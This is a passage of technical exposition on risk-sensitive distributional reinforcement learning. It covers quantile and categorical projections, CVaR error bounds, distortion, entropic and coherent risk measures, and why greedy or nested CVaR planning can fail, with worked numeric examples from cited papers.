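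QR-DQN, which stores N quantiles, avoids the bias in another way. Minimising the Wasserstein distance to one sampled return at a time would pull all N values towards each sample until they all settled at the median, which is 0 for the shortcut. With the quantile loss, each value settles at its own quantile. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that the quantiles at the midpoints of the N slices also minimise the true Wasserstein distance, so the quantile loss leads to the Wasserstein projection without using the Wasserstein distance as a loss.

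*A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lhéritier and Bondoux, 2022) showed that, for fixed quantile levels, the Cramér distance gives the same projection as the 1-Wasserstein distance. The gradients of the quantile loss and the squared Cramér distance also point in the same direction, as long as the quantiles are in order.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that a Bellman update followed by this projection contracts by γ under W∞. It does not in general contract under the other Wasserstein distances. The sampled version is harder to analyse because each step uses only the sign of the error, not its size. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) proves that the sampled version still converges for a fixed policy, although sometimes to a set of possible answers rather than one.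 The proof covers a table with separate estimates for each state, not a neural network.

### Why C51 uses cross-entropy

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to train C51 with the Wasserstein distance, which their convergence proof used, but could not because of the bias. They could not use the KL divergence directly either, because the update moves the atoms off the grid, where the network's distribution has no probability. C51 therefore projects the moved atoms back onto the grid and minimises the cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the network's prediction.

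At first this projection was a heuristic with no theory behind it. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) then proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that it gives the nearest distribution on the grid in Cramér distance. An update followed by this projection contracts by a factor of √γ under that distance. Their convergence proof for learning from samples replaces C51's cross-entropy step with a simpler one, which moves the stored probabilities part of the way towards the target. They left open whether learning with the cross-entropy step converges.

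They also bounded the error that remains after convergence. If all returns lie on the grid's range, the squared Cramér distance to the truth is at most the grid spacing divided by 1 − γ. If a probability of at most q lies outside the range, by a distance of at most δ, the bound becomes

(spacing + 2q²δ) / (1 − γ)

This guarantee is weak for rare disasters. C51's grid from −10 to 10 has a spacing of 0.4. For a disaster at −1000, q is 0.001 and δ is 990, so the extra term is only about 0.002. Moving the disaster from −1000 to −10 raises the bound by half a percent, but changes the shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.01 from −100 to −1. With γ = 0.99, the bound is also too loose to be useful for C51's own grid. It allows a squared distance of 40, although the squared distance between two distributions on a range of 20 can never exceed 20.

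For quantiles, Rowland, Munos and colleagues similarly bound the Wasserstein distance by the range of possible returns divided by 2N(1 − γ). They illustrate the error with a process that has two states, rewards of 2 and −1, and γ = 0.9. The return could reach 20 only if the agent stayed in the better state forever, which has probability zero. With two quantiles, the method nevertheless puts half the probability on 20, because the upper quantile is repeatedly updated from itself. With 100 quantiles, the overall fit is very good, but the top quantile is still 20, so a risk-seeking agent that looks at the best 1% of returns would see only that value.

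### From distance to CVaR

A small Wasserstein distance limits the error in CVaR. Since CVaR is the mean of the quantiles below level α, the difference between the CVaRs of two distributions is

(1/α) × the integral of the difference between their quantiles from level 0 to level α

The error in CVaR is at most 1/α times the integral of the absolute difference between the two distributions' quantiles, taken over the levels that CVaR averages. Extending that integral to all levels cannot make it smaller, and gives the Wasserstein distance W. So the error in CVaR is at most W/α.

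For the shortcut and the copy that misses the disaster, W is 1, so at α = 0.01 the error in CVaR can be at most 1/0.01 = 100. The true CVaR is −100 and the copy's is 0, so the error equals the bound. This happens because the two distributions differ only within the worst 1% of outcomes, and always in the same direction. A small distance between two distributions can therefore come with an error in CVaR that is a hundred times larger.

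VaR has no such bound. If the disaster's probability in a copy were 0.000999 instead of 0.001, the copy's Wasserstein distance from the true distribution would be only 0.001, but its VaR at α = 0.001 would be 0 instead of −1000.

Limiting the CVaR error using the Cramér distance also requires the range of possible returns. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, note that W is at most the Cramér distance times the square root of this range. For the shortcut, this bound is 0.032 × √1000, which is again about 1 and gives the same limit of 100 on the CVaR error.

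The main bound in their paper concerns tasks with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, in which the rewards at each step span a range Δ. The agent knows all the probabilities and works backwards from the last step, storing N quantiles each time. The return spans at most HΔ, so each projection adds a Wasserstein error of at most HΔ/(2N). Without discounting, the Bellman update does not shrink earlier errors, but it does not enlarge them either, so the H errors at most add up to H²Δ/(2N). For a risk measure that gives no quantile level a weight above L, the error is then at most

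L × H² × Δ / (2N)

For CVaR, L = 1/α, so a tail mass ten times smaller requires ten times as many quantiles for the same guarantee. Doubling the length of the task can require four times as many.

Marthe and colleagues tested this on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The exact distribution of the total reward is easy to compute, and they compared it with an approximation using 1,000 quantiles. The Wasserstein error grew with the length of the chain as predicted and was about half the bound. The CVaR errors at α = 0.1 and α = 0.25 also grew with the square of the length, but were so far below the bound that they rescaled the bound by a factor of 5 for the comparison.

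With H = 70, Δ = 1, N = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the error bound is 24.5, while returns range from 0 to 70. The true CVaR is about 28, only 7 below the mean of 35, so the bound is too loose to distinguish a cautious estimate from a risk-neutral one. At α = 0.01, the bound is 245, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 70. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 at this α would take 245,000 quantiles.

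For a single step, the error can equal the bound. For example, storing the shortcut with 500 quantiles can give a CVaR of −200 at α = 0.01, which is wrong by the full 100 that the bound allows. Over many steps, Marthe and colleagues found that each inequality in their proof can be an equality on its own, but apparently not all of them at once, so errors should be smaller than the bound. The bound covers only the error from storing a limited number of quantiles, not errors from learning the probabilities from data.

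## Risk measures that make an agent cautious or bold

To choose between actions, an agent has to reduce each return distribution to a single score, and a risk measure is the rule for computing it. C51, QR-DQN and IQN use the mean by default, but a designer can substitute another measure and keep the same kind of critic. A different measure can change whether the robot takes the shortcut or the detour, even though their return distributions stay the same.

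### Reweighting the quantiles

A distortion risk measure is a weighted mean of the quantiles:

score = the integral of w(τ) × q(τ) over τ from 0 to 1

Here q(τ) is the quantile at level τ and w(τ) is its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The distortion function g(τ) is the total weight of all levels up to τ. For the mean, g(τ) = τ.

The shortcut returns −1000 at levels up to 0.001 and 0 at all higher levels, so its score is −1000 × g(0.001). The detour always returns −2, so its score is −2 under any weights. The agent therefore takes the detour if g(0.001) is above 0.002, which means the measure gives the disaster more than twice its true probability.

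| Measure | g(τ) | Score of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | τ | −1 | Shortcut |
| VaR, α = 0.01 | 0 below α, 1 from α upward | 0 | Shortcut |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | τ/α, but at most 1 | −100 | Detour |
| CVaR, α = 0.001 | τ/α, but at most 1 | −1000 | Detour |
| Upper-tail CVaR, α = 0.01 | 0 up to 1 − α, then rising evenly to 1 | 0 | Shortcut |
| Wang, η = 0.75 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | −9.6 | Detour |
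| Power, k = 3 | 1 − (1 − τ)^k | −3.0 | Detour |
| Prospect theory, η = 0.71 | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) | −7.3 | Detour |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2 | half of each g | −3.0 | Detour |

Upper-tail CVaR averages only the best fraction α of returns, so the severity of a disaster outside that fraction doesn't affect it. This makes an agent risk-seeking, and more so as α shrinks.

The Wang measure comes from insurance pricing. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A positive η makes the agent cautious and a negative η makes it bold. Unlike CVaR, which ignores every return above level α, the Wang measure gives some weight to all levels. When η is positive, it also increases the probability of a disaster by a larger factor the rarer the disaster is. With η = 0.75, the factor is about 10 for a one-in-a-thousand disaster and about 31 for a one-in-a-million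 disaster.

When k is a whole number, the power measure is the mean return of the worst of k independent runs. With k = 2, the shortcut scores −1.999, and the agent still takes it. The bold version, g(τ) = τ^k, is the mean return of the best of k independent runs.

Cumulative prospect theory is a model of how people choose between gambles, and its weighting function exaggerates the probability of rare outcomes, both very good and very bad. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 1000 with probability 0.001, so its mean return is −1. With η = 0.71, the function gives the prize about ten times its true probability, and the ticket scores about +8. An agent with these weights would both avoid the shortcut and buy the ticket. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for this kind of objective and applied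 them to traffic signals. They point out that the objective requires an estimate of the whole return distribution, and that the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

The last row of the table is a spectral risk measure, which never gives a higher quantile more weight than a lower one. Every such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. In this example, the worst fifth of returns have a weight of 3 and the rest 0.5. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) also uses weights that fall exponentially as the quantile level rises. It abbreviates this measure as ERM, which other papers use for the entropic risk measure, a different quantity.

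### Variance and the entropic measure

Another approach subtracts a penalty for spread from the mean:

score = mean − β × variance

The shortcut's variance is 999, so it scores −1.999 at β = 0.001 and about −3 at β = 0.002. The agent switches to the detour between these two settings. The lottery ticket has the same mean and variance as the shortcut, so this measure gives them the same score at every β, even though the shortcut has a small chance of disaster and the ticket has an equally small chance of a prize.

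The entropic risk measure can. Its formula is

score = (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)]

A negative λ gives bad returns exponentially more influence on the score, and a positive λ does the same for good returns. As λ approaches 0, the score approaches the mean return. This score is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson maximised in 1972.

| λ | Score of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
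| 0.002 | −0.43 | Shortcut |
| −0.001 | −1.72 | Shortcut |
| −0.002 | −3.18 | Detour |
| −0.01 | −314 | Detour |

The agent's choice changes when λ is about −0.00126. At λ = −0.002, the lottery ticket scores −1.57, so the agent prefers it to both routes.

For normally distributed returns with mean μ and variance σ², the entropic score is μ + λσ²/2, which is the mean with a variance penalty. (Marthe and colleagues print the formula without the factor of 1/2.) The shortcut's returns are far from normally distributed, so at λ = −0.01 the formula would give −6, while the actual score is −314.

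### Coherence

Researchers in finance have listed properties that any sensible risk measure should have. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for the same list in robotics. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover possible damage, and ask how it should set the amount. A measure is coherent if it meets four requirements, given here for returns instead of costs:

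- Monotonicity: if one action does at least as well as another whatever happens, its score is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score.
- Superadditivity: two risks taken together score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores.

VaR fails the last requirement. Suppose two robots take the shortcut independently, and α = 0.0015. Each robot alone scores 0, because its 0.1% risk of being wrecked is below α. The chance that at least one is wrecked is 0.2%, which is above α, so the pair scores −1000. VaR also ignores how bad the tail is. In an example by Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has costs of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. A second controller has costs of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a tail mass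 of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so the second ranks as better. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

A variance penalty can also violate monotonicity, which is a worse fault. In another of their examples, four equally likely disturbances lead to costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under one controller and 2, 2, 3 and 4 under another. The first controller never costs more than the second, whichever disturbance occurs. But its mean cost plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimizes this sum picks the second. It would make the same mistake using the standard deviation instead of the variance, because the sums would then be 3.62 and 3.58.

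The entropic measure satisfies monotonicity but not positive homogeneity. At λ = −0.001 the robot takes the shortcut, which scores −1.72, over the detour, which scores −2. If the designer doubles every reward, the shortcut's score falls to −6.37 and the detour's only to −4, so the robot takes the detour instead. A designer who rescales the rewards, as many do to make training stable, must therefore rescale λ too. The measure is still a convex risk measure, which *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes as a weaker notion than coherence.

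Majumdar and Pavone add two more requirements. Law invariance means the score depends only on the probabilities of the returns, which is true of anything an agent computes from a return distribution. Comonotone additivity means combining two risks brings no benefit if they always rise and fall together. The measures that meet all six requirements are exactly the mixtures of CVaRs, including the mean and the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone use the term "distortion risk metrics" only for these measures. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term more broadly, to include measures that may fail the earlier requirement about combining risks. VaR and the prospect-theory weighting are distortion measures only in this broader sense.

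Some tasks don't need all six. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of its torso tilt and gaze error. The robot can't handle one without the other, so it is unclear what a benefit from combining them would mean.

### Changing which quantiles IQN samples

An IQN agent can apply a distortion by changing how it draws the quantile levels it feeds to its network. For CVaR at α, Dabney and colleagues draw the levels uniformly between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1. For other measures, they draw a uniform τ and use the quantile at β(τ), where β is a function chosen for the measure. The quantile loss still uses levels from the whole range. The distortion only changes which action the agent picks, both when it acts and when it computes a training target from the next state. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025)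 applies the same method to costs, but draws levels between α and 1 because the worst outcomes are at the top of a cost distribution.

The other method keeps the levels and changes their weights. *DSAC* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2020) multiplies each estimated quantile by the width of its slice and by the slope of g at its level, then adds up the results. With exact quantiles, both methods give the same score if β is the inverse of g. For CVaR, g(τ) = τ/α up to α, and its inverse is ατ. For the Wang measure, taking the inverse reverses the sign of η, so a negative η is cautious in the IQN paper and a positive η is cautious in *DSAC*.

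Confusing g with its inverse can reverse the effect. Dabney and colleagues write that the quantiles are weighted according to β, but the weights come from β's inverse. With the prospect-theory function as β, which is how they use it, the shortcut's disaster gets about 6% of its true probability instead of seven times that probability, so the score is −0.06 and the agent takes the shortcut. Their illustration shows that this choice of β reduces the influence of the tails, whereas people overweight the tails according to prospect theory. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2021) uses a third convention, applying g to the probability of exceeding each return. A concave g is cautious when applied to losses, but under this convention it favours good returns, so an agent that maximises the score becomes bold.

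The two methods also differ when the agent has few quantiles. With 32 equal slices, the lowest midpoint is at 1.6%. At α = 0.01, the weighting method would give every quantile a weight of zero, so the shortcut and the detour would both score 0. Drawing levels from the lowest 1% avoids this but relies on the network being accurate there.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), sampling levels in this way produces policies that maximise the chosen distortion measure. This holds for a single decision, but *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* shows that over many steps the standard method for CVaR may optimise neither static nor nested CVaR.

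### Tests on games and simulated robots

In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tried several distortions on six Atari games. The two risk-averse agents scored much higher than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious of them, which used CVaR at α = 0.1, did worse on Qbert and Space Invaders. The agent with the prospect-theory function performed almost the same as the risk-neutral one. A strongly risk-seeking agent was significantly worse on three games and did not beat the risk-neutral agent on any.

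The scores were averages, so a cautious agent should not have had an advantage. Dabney and colleagues did not determine why it did, but suggested that caution keeps the player alive longer, which earns more points in many games. If so, the distortion helped the agent find a policy with a higher average score, and we can't tell from the scores whether its worst games improved.

Ma and colleagues did measure failures. Their agent is also called DSAC, like the bell-curve agent, but its critic learns quantiles. They trained it with five risk-averse measures on four simulated robots that can fall over, and counted the share of test episodes that ended in a fall. CVaR at α = 0.25 had the lowest failure rate in most tasks, but on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it also had the lowest average return. Falls were common in these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about rare disasters. The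 agent's returns also include a bonus for acting randomly, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge changes the meaning of the risk measures.

Ma and colleagues also tested risk-seeking agents on a task in which a walker has to get over obstacles. These agents ended with higher returns than the risk-neutral one, which the researchers attribute to stronger exploration. But the comparison includes only the best three of six training runs for each method. This selection favours methods whose results vary a lot, so the comparison is weak evidence that risk-seeking helps in a typical run.

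### Choosing the level of risk

The α in CVaR also determines how large an error in the learned probabilities an agent guards against. Any coherent measure equals the lowest mean return over some set of alternative probabilities, as Majumdar and Pavone explain. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome has more than 1/α times its original probability. At α = 0.01, the shortcut's score of −100 is the mean return it would have if the disaster's probability were 10% instead of 0.1%. A designer who thinks the learned probabilities could be too low by a factor of ten can therefore choose α = 0.1. Because this only multiplies the learned probabilities, it can't protect against disasters to which the learned distribution gives zero probability.

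The entropic λ is harder to interpret, and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to using it. A designer can set λ by deciding how large a sure loss they would accept to avoid a particular gamble. A designer who would accept a loss of 2 to avoid the shortcut's risk would set λ to about −0.00126, and one who would accept a loss of 10 would set it to about −0.0036. The 2025 paper instead computes the best policies for all values of λ, so the designer can compare the resulting behaviour. It also uses these policies to find approximate solutions for VaR, CVaR and the probability of falling below a given return. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risks in the same task.

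The most cautious measure scores each action by its worst possible return. Majumdar and Pavone object that a self-driving car designed this way would never leave the garage. Even moderate caution makes learning harder, because a smaller α leaves less data to learn from. Moghimi and Ku trained agents to optimize different risk measures of the whole episode's return in a simulated trading task and a game about landing a spacecraft in wind.

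| Trained to maximise | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR, α = 0.2 | Landing: mean | Landing: CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.78 | −0.44 | 23.3 | −12.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2 | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

In trading, a smaller α improved the tail and lowered the mean, as intended. In the landing game, the agent trained for CVaR at α = 0.2 had a worse CVaR at that level than the agent trained for the mean. Moghimi and Ku attribute this partly to CVaR ignoring what the agent could learn from good episodes. The mixed objective had the best results on both measures. But the ranking is uncertain, because tail scores in the landing game varied more between training runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 21, than between agents.

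### The risk level as an input

A designer may not know the right risk level α before deployment. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should be careful near pedestrians but might then be too timid to pass through a narrow gap. Their agent takes α as an extra input to both its policy and its critic. During training, it draws a random α for each episode and a new one for each stored experience it learns from. The user can then change α at any time without retraining.

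The test ran the agent for 10 episodes in each of 50 new simulated environments. The robot had either a narrow field of view or only one in ten of its distance readings. The table compares the agent with SAC, a standard agent that learns only the mean return.

| Agent | Collisions, narrow view | Reward, narrow view | Collisions, sparse readings | Reward, sparse readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
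| α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

Collisions mostly fell as α decreased, although with the narrow view α = 0.25 was no safer than 0.5 and earned less reward. Even at α = 1, where the agent is risk-neutral, it collided less often than SAC, so part of its improvement over SAC comes from something other than caution. Doubling a risk-neutral agent's collision penalty helped less, and it still had 1.58 collisions with the narrow view and 0.81 in the sparse setting. Choi and colleagues also tested the agents on a real robot, driving once in each direction along a 54-metre office course. SAC collided five times in total, while their agent collided once at α = 0.75 and never at α = 0.25.

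An agent can also set its own risk level. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) argue that no fixed level suits every state, so their agent chooses a new one at each step according to how unfamiliar the situation is. They measure unfamiliarity by training a network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights, because the imitation is poor in states unlike those seen in training. On simulated walking robots, this method reduced failure rates by up to a factor of seven compared with agents that had a fixed risk level or ignored risk. The agent is more cautious in unfamiliar states, but it still applies that caution to the learned return distribution, which may not include a possible disaster.

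## Why applying a risk measure at every step can fail

The usual way to make a distributional agent cautious is to have it pick, in every state, the action whose return distribution has the highest CVaR. This works for a single decision, but over several decisions it can lead to a plan with a needlessly low CVaR, even if the agent knows every return distribution exactly.

Part of the difficulty is that the CVaR of a sequence of decisions can mean two things. Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole episode, so static CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean return of the worst tenth of episodes. Nested risk, also called dynamic risk, applies the measure again at every step. It scores an action by the CVaR of the next reward plus the discounted score of the next state:

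D(s,a) = CVaR of [R + γ × the highest D(S′,a′)]

Replacing CVaR with the mean turns this into the ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy. The static and nested scores then agree, because a mean of means is the overall mean. They can differ under CVaR because a CVaR of CVaRs is generally not the overall CVaR.

Nested risk is time-consistent, unlike static risk. Coache and Jaimungal (2022) explain this property in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* by comparing two plans that are identical up to some later time. If the first plan will be at least as good as the second from that time on, it should not be worse now. An agent that violates this can prefer one plan at the start and another halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

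### A lottery with two decisions

Suppose an agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.75, so it ignores the best quarter of outcomes. At the start, it can take a sure 6.3 or enter a lottery. Half the time, the lottery pays 5 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 8 or 30 with equal probability. There is no discounting.

| Plan | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
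|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Enter, then take the 10 | 7.5 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Enter, then gamble | 12 | 6.0 | 8.44 |

If the agent enters and takes the 10, the worst 75% of episodes are the 50% that pay 5 and half of those that pay 10, with a mean of 6.67. If it gambles instead, the worst 75% are the episodes that pay 5 or 8, with a mean of 6.0. The episodes that pay 30 are exactly the best quarter, so they don't count toward static CVaR. The best plan by static CVaR is to enter and take the 10.

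The nested calculation begins at the second decision. The worst 75% of the gamble's outcomes include all of the 8s and half of the 30s, with a mean of 15.33, so the gamble beats the sure 10. At the first decision, 15.33 replaces the gamble, so entering is an even chance of 5 or 15.33, which has a CVaR of 8.44. The best plan by nested CVaR is to enter and gamble.

An agent that greedily picks the highest CVaR in each state optimizes neither static nor nested CVaR. At the second decision, it plans to gamble because the gamble's CVaR is 15.33 and the alternative's is 10. At the start, the true return distribution of entering under that plan has a CVaR of only 6.0, so the agent takes the 6.3 instead. It could have achieved 6.67 under static CVaR or 8.44 under nested CVaR.

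The greedy agent chooses wrongly because it uses α = 0.75 at both decisions. Measured from the start, the worst 75% of episodes include all of the 50% that pay 5. The remaining 25% come from the episodes that reach the second decision and make up half of them. The agent should therefore use α = 0.5 there, which gives the gamble a CVaR of 8 and makes the sure 10 better. An agent that began its episode at the second decision would be right to use 0.75 and gamble. The best action in a state can thus depend on how the agent got there, which a policy based only on the current state cannot take into account.

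### Failure even when no memory is needed

Greedy CVaR can fail even when the best policy always takes the same action in the same state, regardless of the past. Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that repeated Bellman updates with greedy CVaR can still settle on a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR in this case.

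Their proof uses small examples with unspecified probabilities. In one of them, with numbers filled in, an agent receives 1 with probability one half. If it fails, it can take a sure 0.01 or try once more for the 1, again with probability one half. At α = 0.4, the second try has a CVaR of 0, because its worst 40% of outcomes are all 0. The greedy agent therefore takes the 0.01, and its static CVaR from the start is 0.01. If it always tried again, it would end with nothing in only a quarter of episodes, and its static CVaR would be 0.375.

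Lim and Malik also trained agents on a task with three decisions in a row. One action gives an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other gives an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. High and low rewards partly cancel over three decisions, so an agent that cares about the total can accept more risk per decision than one that judges each reward alone. For α above about 0.63, the best fixed policy always chooses the riskier action. At the last decision, the greedy agent avoids that action for any α below about 0.83, because it ignores the rewards it has already collected. The greedy agent is too cautious in this task, and its CVaR was lower than that of the paper's corrected agent at every level tested.

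In Lim and Malik's experiments on the Atari game Asterix, at α = 0.25, the greedy agent had a worse mean and CVaR than a risk-neutral one. Dabney and colleagues had earlier found that greedy caution raised the average score on the same game. However, Lim and Malik measured the discounted return from the start, which gives the most weight to the early part of the game. They did three training runs and warn that longer training might change the outcome.

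The correction keeps a threshold that changes as rewards arrive. Moghimi and Ku point out that it covers only the case where the best policy needs no memory, and *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that it lacks a convergence proof and works only for CVaR. The negative result has held up better. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) applies that result to distributional methods published as late as 2024, and adds that most methods for static CVaR still search only among policies that ignore the past.

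### What step-by-step planning can optimise

CVaR is not an unlucky choice of measure. Marthe and colleagues asked which measures an agent can optimise by working backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the highest score in each state and passing its full return distribution to the step before. They assumed a fixed number of steps, no discounting and known probabilities, so that only the measure itself could cause a failure. They proved that among measures that vary continuously with the return distribution, only the mean and the entropic risk measure always give an optimal policy. (Measures that rank all distributions in the same order count as one.)

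Their proof requires the measure to have two properties. One is independence, which means that if one distribution scores higher than another, it must still score higher after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third distribution. Otherwise the best action in one state would depend on what might have happened in a different state.

CVaR fails this test in the lottery. The gamble's CVaR is 15.33, against 10 for the alternative, but the ranking reverses when each is mixed with an even chance of 5, giving 6.0 for the gamble and 6.67 for the alternative. VaR also fails. At α = 0.75, the gamble's VaR is 30 against 10 before mixing and 8 against 10 afterwards. VaR is not continuous, so the main theorem does not cover it, but the independence requirement still rules it out.

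The translation property requires that adding the same amount to every return, such as the reward an agent has already collected, never reverses the order in which a measure ranks two distributions. CVaR has this property, but many other sensible measures don't. Suppose an agent maximises the mean of the square root of its return and chooses between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 9. The sure 3 scores 1.73 and the gamble 1.5, so it takes the 3. If it has already earned 16, the totals are 19 for the sure option and 16 or 25 for the gamble. The scores are now 4.36 and 4.5, so it should gamble. An agent that plans backwards from the last step has to make this choice before it knows how much it will have earned.

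Together, the two properties leave very little room. By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, any continuous measure with the independence property ranks distributions by the mean of some function f of the return. Marthe and colleagues then take an even gamble between 0 and a small amount h, and the sure amount that the agent values equally. The translation property requires the two to stay equally good when the same x is added to both. Differentiating this condition twice with respect to h, and setting h to 0, gives

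f″(x) = β f′(x)

for some constant β. If β is 0, f is a straight line and the measure is the mean. Otherwise f is an exponential, which gives the entropic measure.

The entropic measure therefore has its own Bellman equation, which Howard and Matheson already used in 1972:

Q(s,a) = U(R) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × the highest Q(S′,a′))]

Here U(R) is the entropic score of the next reward. In the lottery with λ = −0.1, the gamble scores 13.9 at the second decision, compared with 10 for taking the 10. At the first decision, entering with the plan to gamble scores 8.5, compared with 7.2 for entering with the plan to take the 10. The gamble ranks higher at both decisions, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

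This equation uses only one number per state and action, so an agent does not need a return distribution to optimise the measures that step-by-step planning can optimise exactly. Marthe and colleagues conclude that learning distributions helps in other ways, for example by making training more stable. Their theorem is about choosing actions, so an agent can still use the learned distribution to estimate CVaR or any other measure for a fixed policy, within the limits of how the distribution is represented.

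Discounting makes the result stricter. The order must then stay the same when every return is multiplied by γ, as well as when a constant is added. The entropic measure does not meet this condition, for the same reason that doubling the rewards can change which option it ranks higher, so only the mean is left. In 1987, Chung and Sobel published a way around this, in which the agent uses a different λ at each step. A return that begins at step h is multiplied by γ^h when measured from the start, so the right value is λγ^h. (Marthe and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign.) The best policy then depends on the time as well as the state. With λ = −0.002 and γ = 0.99, the robot prefers the detour to the shortcut at the beginning of an episode, but from about step 46 onward it would take the shortcut, because λγ^h is then closer to zero than −0.00126.

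### Carrying a risk level along

In the lottery, the right α fell from 0.75 at the start to 0.5 at the second decision. This suggests a remedy: let the agent carry the current risk level with it and update the level at each step. Pflug and Pichler derived a formula for this. If the next state is s with probability p(s), then

CVaR at α = the minimum over weights z(s) of the sum of z(s) × CVaR at level αz(s)/p(s) from state s

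The weights must add up to 1, and no level may exceed 1. For the plan that takes the 10, the minimum occurs with a weight of 2/3 on the outcome that pays 5 and 1/3 on the second decision. The level at the second decision is then 0.75 × (1/3)/0.5 = 0.5, as it should be, and the total is 6.67.

The formula is correct for a fixed policy. In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues used it to find the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level, and many later methods did the same. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a fine grid can cover them, whereas the rewards collected so far can take a much wider range of values. Several papers argued that the method finds the optimal policy if the grid is fine enough.

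*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false no matter how fine the grid is. In its counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state always returns 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If it takes the certain 0, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method calculates it as 4.

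The method finds 4 because it chooses the actions and the weights in the wrong order. To calculate the true CVaR, we fix a policy first and then find the weights that give it the lowest total. The method sets the weights first and lets the agent respond with its best action. With a weight of 1 on the state with the choice, the agent would gamble and score 40. With a weight of 0.4, it would take the sure 0, and the total would be 6. The lowest total comes at a weight of 0.6, where the level in that state is also 0.6. Both actions score 0 there, and the remaining weight of 0.4 on the sure 10 gives the 4. Because the actions tie, the calculation doesn't determine which one the agent should take, although one of them has a true CVaR of −14.

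According to Hau and colleagues, the finding refutes optimality claims in several papers and affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. It does not affect methods that add the reward collected so far to the state. A similar method for VaR is also unaffected, because the VaR formula maximizes over risk levels, while the CVaR formula minimizes over them. Choosing actions is a maximization too, and two maximizations can be done in either order.

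Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to contradictory risk levels. They proved that the method never underestimates a policy's CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. An error arises when the levels needed to compute the true CVaR conflict with the actions the policy takes at those levels. In an example with α = 0.5, the worst half of episodes all pass through one state, so the level in that state should be 1. But the policy takes the action that leads to those episodes only at levels of 0.5 or less, so no assignment of levels can satisfy both conditions.

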